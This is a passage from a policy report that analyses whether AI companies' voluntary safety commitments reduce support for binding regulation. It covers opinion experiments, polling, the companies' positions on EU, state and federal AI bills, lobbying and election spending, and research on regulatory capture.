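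| Group | All companies, strong measure | All companies, weak measure | Half the companies, strong measure | Half the companies, weak measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon supporters | 20 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Petition signers | 20 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Government officials | 12 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The number of companies taking part mattered much more than how much they promised. A weak measure by the whole industry reduced support for the laws by at least twice as much as a strong measure by half of it. A stronger measure reduced activists' support somewhat more than a weaker one. The strength of the measure made no difference to the general public's support, which still fell substantially, and most when every company joined.

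Another experiment, with 608 officials, varied the share of companies taking part. Support for the law fell by only 2 to 4 points when half to three quarters of the industry joined, but by 8 points when 95% joined and 14 when all did. An industry that wants to avoid a law therefore has good reason to seek a promise weak enough for every company to accept.

Malhotra (2019) describes simulations of how these shifts in opinion could affect political outcomes. Supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry took a weak measure, and 4% when it took a strong one. These figures are much less reliable than the shifts in opinion because they depend on how the simulations turn opinions into political victories. Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate what they do for the environment, may be effective.

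People asked the same question twice may change their answer because they think the researchers expect it. Malhotra and colleagues checked this in 2018 with two new experiments on about 2,000 people each, in which some participants rated the law only once. The results were about the same. The samples may not represent activists and officials in general, however. Only 16% of the petition signers and about 9% of the officials whom the researchers emailed completed the survey, and three quarters of those officials worked in local government.

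The wording of the scenarios also limits what the experiments can establish. Participants had to suppose that the companies had agreed to the measure and then say what the government should do "if all tuna fishing companies take these steps". The experiments therefore measured how people respond when they assume companies will keep their word, but a company trying to avoid a law can usually offer only a promise.

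The survey also offered only one law on each issue. Someone who no longer wants to ban plastic containers might still support a law requiring the 70% recycled content, and a fall in support for the ban would not show that.

### When a promise increases support for a law

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, asked how a corporate change affects support for a law requiring the same change. They considered whether people might decide that companies were already dealing with the problem, or whether the announcement might alert them to a problem that needed a law. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, which appears to describe the same project, uses the example of McDonald's giving up eggs from caged hens. Its customers might then see less need for a law against cages, or become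 more willing to support one.

Dana and Nadler's two studies suggest that such announcements can increase support for legislation, though the effect depends on a person's politics. The researchers propose that legislators use corporate endorsements when informing the public about a bill. A company that adopts a practice to prevent a law could therefore help it pass. DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs had a similar effect on governments.

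### When someone calls the promise a lie

In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) surveyed 2,112 Swiss citizens of voting age about either plastic waste from shops or carbon emissions from imported cars. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read a description of the industry's voluntary measures, based on companies' real statements. A third read the same description and then what looked like a magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing. The article about shops said that paper packaging was no better for the environment than plastic, and that green claims were often "a bold lie".

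People who read the accusation rated the companies' measures as 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than those who read the neutral text, and were more likely to think that protecting the environment was against the companies' interests. But they were not significantly more likely to want a law, whether it required companies to publish reports or forced drastic cuts in the use of disposable products or petrol cars. The one partial exception was compulsory reporting by car importers, for which support was 0.27 points higher among people who read the accusation than among those who read only about the voluntary measures.

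Kolcava found no clear average difference in support for laws between people who read only about the voluntary measures and people who read the neutral text. The forestalling explanation predicts that the first group should want less law. The largest change in the four comparisons (two industries and two kinds of law) was a fall of 0.22 points, which is equivalent to less than 4 points on the 100-point scale of the American experiments and small enough to be chance.

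### Why the results differ

In the American study, Malhotra and colleagues told people to assume that the companies' measures would happen. In the Swiss study, Kolcava showed people what companies said about themselves. Those who read these statements gave the companies more credit for effort than those who didn't, but did not rate the measures as more effective. People who don't believe that a promise will reduce the problem have no reason to want a law less. Many Swiss voters also had existing views on plastic waste and car emissions, which were prominent political issues, so a short text was less likely to change their minds.

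The experiments also differed in how far the law went beyond what the companies had promised. In the American experiments the law usually went much further, as when food companies offered labels and the law would have banned modified food. Reliable labels give people a reason to think a ban is unnecessary. Dana and Nadler instead asked about laws requiring what companies had already chosen to do. When a large restaurant chain gives up caged eggs, people can infer that other companies could manage it too, and a law would only make them catch up. The same person could consistently respond in both ways.

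Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In Switzerland, people on the political left and people who cared strongly about the environment wanted less government intervention after reading about the voluntary measures. People on the right moved slightly the other way, though not by enough to rule out chance. Kolcava did not randomly assign political views, so these differences are only suggestive, but they fit the large drops among American activists. Because activists are the people most likely to campaign for a law, a promise that persuades only them could help a company even if average opinion hardly changes.

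The experiments support a limited version of the forestalling explanation. A promise reduces demand for a law mainly when people believe it, when nearly every company joins, and when the law would go well beyond the promise. Based on Kolcava's results, critics who later expose a weak promise may damage the companies' reputation without creating much new support for regulation.

### What may carry over to AI

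No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' safety commitments reduce support for AI laws. The closest evidence comes from experiments on company promises about fish, plastic and cars, which vary in their relevance to AI.

Full participation probably matters for AI companies' promises too. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so an industry-wide promise is easier to arrange than among thousands of fishing boats, but one prominent refusal could undermine it. Partial participation may reassure people even less in AI, because protecting a fifth of the tuna's waters saves some tuna, whereas one dangerous model could do great harm however careful the other developers are. The public may therefore care more about how many companies have signed a commitment than about what it says.

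The public may also be indifferent to how strict a company's safety framework is. In the American experiments, the stronger promise had no greater effect on the public, even though people could easily compare 20% with 40%. The technical tests in two companies' safety frameworks would be much harder to compare. A company that wanted only to calm the public would then gain little by making its framework stricter. Officials and activists might notice the difference, since both gave at least a little more credit for stronger measures.

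The size of the American effects is a poor guide to AI, because the researchers told participants to assume that companies would keep their agreements. Most AI safety promises are voluntary, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept them. People who know this should give the promises less weight, but others may react much as the American participants did, at least until a company publicly breaks its word.

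The effect should also depend on which law is proposed. If every leading developer promised to let outsiders test its models before release, the American experiments suggest that support for a ban on more powerful models might fall. But Dana and Nadler's results suggest that support for a law requiring the same tests could rise, because the companies would have shown that they could operate under it. A company that wants to avoid all binding constraints would then face a trade-off.

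### What the 2026 polls can add

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters whether companies should have to submit their most advanced models for government safety review before release, or should be free to choose. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 65% preferred required review and 22% preferred voluntary review. Voters also preferred safety standards led by the government to standards that companies set and checked themselves, by 62% to 24%.

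President Trump had created a voluntary framework for this kind of review on June 2, eight days before the survey began, as Parekh notes. Two questions before the one on required review, all respondents read that the government was already working with major AI companies to test models before release. Most still preferred a requirement, but because everyone read the same text, the poll can't show how they would have answered without it. Perhaps 75% would have wanted required review if they had never heard of voluntary testing. In that case, hearing about it would have reduced demand by 10 points and still left a large majority. An experiment could have measured the effect by giving the information to a random half of the sample and comparing the two halves.

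The institute's own results also depend heavily on the alternatives offered. According to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on the poll, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the only other option was no regulation, but only 21% did when the other option was mandatory safety measures. As in the American experiments, people seem much less interested in a drastic law once a milder safeguard is available. But the milder safeguard here was also a law, so the comparison does not show whether a company's promise would have the same effect.

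The following week, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about motives in a survey it sponsored itself. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% said both equally, and 33% were unsure. Such distrust could also make promises less effective, but the question was about proposed regulations, and someone may suspect a company's motives while still believing that it will run its tests. And in Switzerland, making people more suspicious of companies did not make them much keener on new laws.

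A direct experiment on AI would be cheap to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups. The first would be told nothing about company promises, the second that every leading developer had promised to test its models before release, the third that all but one had, and the fourth that every one had but could withdraw the promise at will. Everyone would then rate two laws, one requiring those tests and one letting the government block a release. If support for the blocking law were lower in the second group than in the first, but not in the fourth, the promise would have reduced support only among people who were not told that companies could withdraw it.

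## What companies said and what they did on actual bills

Sam Altman asked the US Senate to license powerful AI models in 2023, then opposed a system of government approval before release in 2025. On May 16, 2023, he asked a Judiciary subcommittee for a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also asked for independent audits and safety tests that models must pass. On May 8, 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him in the Commerce Committee how harmful it would be for America to copy Europe with a heavy-handed process of prior approval. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". He asked instead for one light federal framework and said he could hardly imagine complying with fifty sets of state rules.

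The two statements do not fully contradict each other. Cruz asked a loaded question, and a person can want licences for a few extreme systems while disliking prior approval in general. But Altman did not draw that distinction in his answer. An agency that can revoke a licence imposes a binding constraint, which a light framework may not do.

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, published in May 2023, also proposed licences for the most capable models. In June 2023, Google told the Commerce Department that existing agencies should each regulate AI in their own field, and it never asked for a licensing agency. The charge that companies called for strict rules and then changed their minds therefore fits OpenAI and perhaps Microsoft, but not Google.

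### The European law

The European Union was already writing its AI Act when Altman first testified. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent European officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that use a model for something risky, not on the company that builds it. The final Act does not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk, though it gives their developers separate duties.

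The Act presumes that the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, carry systemic risk. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, examine a model, order a company to withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Of the laws discussed here, the Act gives a regulator the most power over a company that disagrees with it.

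In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, though Google said that the Act and the code might slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. These choices are weak evidence of the companies' views on binding rules, because the Act applies to them whether or not they sign. Signing gave companies an easier way to show compliance, while Meta must show it some other way.

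### California's two bills

California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol, build in a way to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. After serious harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sued, asked a judge to stop the conduct, and sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

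OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the federal government should make the rules for the most advanced models, and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of the state. Meta mainly objected that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to download. Anthropic asked for amendments, including removing a new state agency and penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. Legislators made several of these changes, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying it singled out models by size and ignored whether they were used in risky settings.

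Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, required much less. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, it requires the biggest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it. AiNews noted that legislators removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law gives nobody the power to stop a release, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

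Much of what SB 53 requires was already normal practice. In its endorsement, Anthropic pointed out that it published a safety framework and detailed test reports, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to disclose less. That is a reasonable argument for making the practice mandatory, but Anthropic was still endorsing a rule it mostly followed already.

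OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 before it passed. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. The federal agreements were voluntary, so under OpenAI's proposal a company could have satisfied a binding state law by signing one. Technology trade groups opposed the bill. Meta called it a positive step only after Newsom signed it.

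### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. The original RAISE Act would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it. The amended law follows California's closely. It drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, much faster than in California, and a new office inside the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

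OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's amended law while calling for a federal one. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, without the power to stop a release, which was in the version the legislature first passed.

### Two kinds of bill in Illinois

In Illinois, OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected developers of frontier models (those trained with more than $100 million of computing power) from liability for critical harms, according to Quartz (2026). These harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, $1 billion in property damage, or someone's use of the model to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A company would have lost the protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or had not published its safety and transparency reports.

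Under this bill, a developer that was merely careless could have avoided paying the victims by publishing its reports. OpenAI said in its statement of support that such approaches focus on reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems. This argument has some merit, because the protection would have given companies a reason to publish. But experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass. A competing bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable for catastrophes and for severe harm to children.

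Illinois adopted a different frontier-model law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. It requires developers to publish how they follow industry safety standards and what their models can do, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). While the state's frontier-model bill was advancing, the newspaper group CNHI reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both testified for it. OpenAI argued that the bill could help create a national standard limited to the most capable models and the worst harms. OpenAI therefore supported both a new legal duty and a shield from liability in Illinois in the same year. A company could want both because each would replace an unpredictable lawsuit with a document that it knows how to write.

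The two companies then disagreed over a bill in Massachusetts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic praised the state Senate's version for raising safety standards, while OpenAI objected to it in letters and recommended a requirement like the one in Illinois. This suggests that OpenAI expected the Massachusetts requirements to be stricter than Illinois's.

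### Attempts at a federal override

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without adding federal safety rules to replace them. Minkin (2025), writing for the campaign group Issue One, says the largest technology companies heavily backed the proposal, and the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to keep it. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House to override state rules and offer developers a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

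Anthropic opposed the freeze. In a newspaper essay in June 2025, Amodei asked Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1 on July 1. Supporters failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, and in December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois survived.

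By 2026, proposals to override state AI laws usually included federal duties as well. A draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a version as the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were preparing another bill. People cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) considered it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan,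 2026).

None of these bills had become law by early December. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers were far from agreement and that Trump still opposed regulation. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January.

### Anthropic's own draft

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for stronger regulation than any large developer had publicly requested since Altman's licensing proposal. It wanted governments to be able to block or deter the release of models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The rules would cover only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than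 $1 billion in spending on AI research and development, perhaps five companies including Anthropic. Anthropic also wanted federal law to override state rules only if it was at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal, according to Quartz and a Reuters story in the Miami Herald (2026).

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) describes its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure,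 outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those laws make up most of what California, New York and Illinois had enacted, often with Anthropic's support.

An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. If a test revealed a biological weapons risk three days before a Friday launch, the evaluator could lawfully wait until the launch to report it. Commerce would then still have to write a petition and win in court to block the model. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would give no special weight to Commerce's or the evaluator's opinion, and would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

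Developers could also pay their evaluators, provided that the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would register with Commerce but certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act provides for standards and licensing. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The false passes in Gujarat's pollution audits give some reason to believe this. Hashim also objects that Commerce could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. That reliance on Congress is strange, because the company making the proposal describes political institutions as too slow for AI.

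The draft was stronger in some ways. Hashim, one of its sharpest critics, says it has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. It would also have let a court order a company to withdraw a model before anyone was hurt, which no state law does.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered critics of the draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that congressional offices had asked to see the June proposals as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the language on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He argued that a power to halt models needed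 protection against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever used it. He also defended the damage thresholds as the same ones California uses. But California uses them to define the risks that companies must assess and report, while the draft would have used them to decide when the government could act.

Critics offered a less flattering explanation for the court requirement. Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from an executive branch that had already targeted it. Mowshowitz writes that the company seemed more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. That fear has some basis, because a federal export-control order led Anthropic to take its newest models offline earlier in 2026. A company can reasonably want a judge between itself and a hostile official, but the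 draft also specified what the judge was to weigh in the developer's favor.

Anthropic's account of the draft has changed. When Politico published it, a spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework and contained "sensible policies", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). On December 7 Amodei said he had not read the text and his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If so, the draft is poor evidence of what Amodei personally wants, though it is still good evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists were willing to accept from Congress.

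### Positions and outcomes

The table lists the five companies' clearest positions. Microsoft spoke in its own name less often than the others on the state bills, so its record is the thinnest.

| Text | Who could enforce it | Company positions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | European Commission, by fines or by ordering a withdrawal | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft sought lighter duties; these three and Anthropic signed the code; Meta refused | In force |
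| California SB 1047 | State attorney general, through the courts | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic cautiously in favour after amendments | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general, by fines of up to $1 million | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted other commitments to count as compliance; Meta positive after it passed | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general, by fines of up to $3 million | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the amended version | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
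| Illinois SB 3444 | Nobody new; it would have limited victims' lawsuits | OpenAI in favour | No reported enactment |
| Illinois SB 315 | State authorities | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour | Signed in July 2026 |
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws | Courts, against the states | Google, Meta and Microsoft in favour through lobbyists; Anthropic against | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal government, with licensed evaluators | Anthropic circulated a draft that critics call weaker | Before Congress; lapses in January unless passed |
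| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department, with a court's approval | Written by Anthropic | Not introduced; Anthropic has promised changes |

### Lobbying money

US companies must report what they spend lobbying the federal government. Meta reported $26.29 million for 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The next table compares each company's average quarter in 2025 with the second quarter of 2026, in millions of dollars. The 2026 figures come from a tally by Issue One (2026). The 2025 figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, except those for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and OpenAI's comes from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*.

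| Company | All of 2025 | Average quarter in 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 6.6 | nearly 6 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13.10 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | 2.3 | about 3 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | just under 3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Meta still spends the most on lobbying, but its spending has levelled off. It reported $7.1 million for the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026) and $5.9 million for the third (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Its nine-month total was about $19 million, slightly behind its 2025 pace. Spending by AI developers is growing fastest, from a low base. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than five times as much in the second quarter of 2026.

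Lobbying spending also rose across the industry. Issue One counted $41.8 million from 11 large companies and their main trade associations in the first half of 2026, about 10% more than a year earlier. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's growth rates imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures for them total $4.4 million. The two groups must count differently, so their figures do not form a single series.

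These disclosures list the subjects, and often the bills, that a company lobbied on, but not which side it took or how much it spent on each. Axios reports that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards. Some of Anthropic's lobbying money went toward asking the government to regulate it. Meta also lobbies on subjects unrelated to AI safety. A company's positions on bills are a better guide to what it wants than its total lobbying spending, which measures how much access it can afford.

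### Election money

Election spending shows more clearly which policies the money supports, because the two main political networks in AI openly disagree. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Both are super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports all of this and puts AI committees' total spending in the 2026 midterms at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

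The largest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-authored the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI laws. OpenAI had welcomed the amended RAISE Act six months earlier, while its president, Brockman, was helping to pay for the campaign against Bores. Because the donations are Brockman's own, OpenAI can still say that it supports such laws.

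Leading the Future did poorly in November. Its committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of their victories to anger about AI data centres. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

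A high win rate would not have proved much either. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that the cryptocurrency industry's committees give small amounts to candidates who are certain to win, which rewards friendly politicians and makes the committees look powerful. The industry's main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Stan reports that Leading the Future likewise spent most of its roughly $10 million in the general election on safe seats. Such spending may still influence a legislator who wants to avoid facing an $8 million campaign, regardless of who would win.

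### Does one federal rule beat fifty?

Companies that oppose state bills most often argue that a single national rule would be better. A developer releases the same model in every state, and conflicting rules would cost it money without making anyone safer. Even Anthropic prefers a federal law. It said it endorsed SB 53 because AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports.

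The state laws conflict much less than the argument implies. New York amended its law to resemble California's, and OpenAI itself recommended that Massachusetts follow Illinois's approach. A company can publish one safety framework in every state, although it must meet the shortest reporting deadline. The argument would be stronger if states began to require different tests or different safeguards in the model itself.

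The ten-year freeze is the best test of whether a company's public support for oversight is sincere, because it would have removed state rules without creating a federal one. Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for it. They may have expected Congress to act later, but they would have had much less reason to press for a federal law once the states could no longer act. Anthropic opposed the freeze in 2025. Its draft bill of October 2026 was less consistent with its support for oversight, because it would have replaced state laws with a federal system that Anthropic's own allies considered too weak. Anthropic had said in June that it would accept an override of state laws only in exchange for a rigorous federal law.

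### Was the bill badly drafted, or the method wrong?

Some critics of SB 1047 had no product to protect. AiNews reports that one of them, the policy analyst Dean Ball, later praised SB 53 for its "respect for technical reality". A company that had objected only to the drafting of SB 1047 should have supported SB 53 too, but OpenAI, Google and Meta did not endorse it before it passed.

Even so, the comparison can't show why companies supported SB 53, because the bill was both better drafted and much less demanding. It dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on dangerous releases. A company may have supported it for the better drafting or because it let the company keep control of releases. New York's original bill was a better test because it could have stopped a release, and the companies publicly welcomed the bill only after the ban was removed.

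In 2023 OpenAI itself proposed the prior approval it now rejects, so it is hard for the company to argue that it opposed only particular methods and not the goal of safety. The more plausible defence is that Altman changed his mind. Chinese developers had nearly caught up by early 2025, and a slow licensing office might have lost America its lead without making Chinese models any safer. But if that was the reason, OpenAI should support prior approval once it covers the main competitors or works quickly enough, and it has not offered to do so in its positions on the bills so far.

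### Who has backed a rule that cost it something

A rule burdens a company if it forces the company to do what it would not otherwise have done, or exposes it to a penalty it could otherwise have avoided. By that standard, Anthropic has the best record of the five. It endorsed SB 53 when no other large developer would, testified for the Illinois bill, supported the Massachusetts bill over OpenAI's objections, and opposed the ten-year freeze while other companies' lobbyists were defending it. The direct burden was mostly small, because Anthropic already published much of what these laws require. The political burden was larger. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, publicly accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators.

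The June framework would have cost Anthropic far more than any of these laws. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a penalty of just 1% of revenue would be $100 million, a hundred times California's maximum for one violation. But the framework was a proposal, and the bill Anthropic's staff drafted from it would make it hard to block a dangerous model.

OpenAI has also supported enforceable rules, in Illinois and, after the amendments, in New York. Both laws mainly require documents and reports. It has opposed or tried to soften the bills that went further, and SB 3444 would have lowered its costs after a disaster. Google and Microsoft signed the European code, which added some work, but the law had already passed. Neither has a clear record of supporting an American bill that would have constrained it, and both had lobbyists working for the freeze. Meta has been consistent in that it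 never asked for a licensing agency, but its record is the weakest. It refused to sign the European code, opposed SB 1047, and praised SB 53 only when it was too late to affect the outcome.

None of the five has endorsed an American bill, written by someone else, that would let a government stop a release before harm occurs. Anthropic came closest with its cautious letter on SB 1047. All of them will probably have another chance to endorse one in the new Congress, since the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft both have bipartisan sponsors who can reintroduce them in January.

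## Studies that measure industry influence on AI policy

California's and New York's AI bills lost their strictest provisions before the laws took their final form. Large AI companies had opposed provisions of that kind, but that doesn't show that the companies caused the change. Several research teams have looked for industry influence across many cases by coding news stories, counting the sources cited in public comments and interviewing policy experts. They learned much more about how companies try to shape AI policy than about how often the companies succeed.

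### What would prove capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. A company that persuades legislators to drop a useless test has influenced them but not captured them, because the outcome is not against the public interest. A bad law that legislators write without industry influence is not capture either.

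Scholars have often claimed regulatory capture on thinner evidence. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) discusses an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that established the commission supervising railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He also expected the commission to come to share the railroads' point of view. The letter clearly explains why a company might welcome a weak overseer, and scholars have repeatedly cited it as proof that the railroads had captured the commission. But it is only one interested lawyer's prediction and doesn't show what the commission went on to do.

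A match between a rule and an industry's wishes is also weak evidence of industry influence. According to the book's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, several generations of researchers have found such matches, but few have ruled out other explanations. For instance, officials may have been representing their constituents, or the industry and the public may have wanted the same thing. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final Act exempts AI systems released under open-source licences, apart from high-risk systems and a few other uses. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, present this as a case of industry securing an exemption. Google got much of what it asked for, but the exemption also benefits universities and hobbyists who give software away, and legislators may have intended to help them.

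### Tactics in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to catalogue the industry's tactics. It lists 27 "capture mechanisms" in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. Two members of the team read each of 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms.

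The team checked the list against 25 articles, drawn at random from those its members had collected because they dealt with regulation and capture. The other 75 articles were Reuters stories published around three global AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team searched Google News for these, kept only Reuters because of its reputation for accuracy, and selected headlines containing words such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" or "rule". All 25 of the collected articles and 64 of the 75 Reuters stories contained at least one mechanism.

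The most frequent categories were influence over research and debate, and evasion of the law, which covers ignoring a law and interpreting it in a self-serving way. The team also found 49 articles containing arguments that it considers rationalizations of capture. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest and competitiveness were also common.

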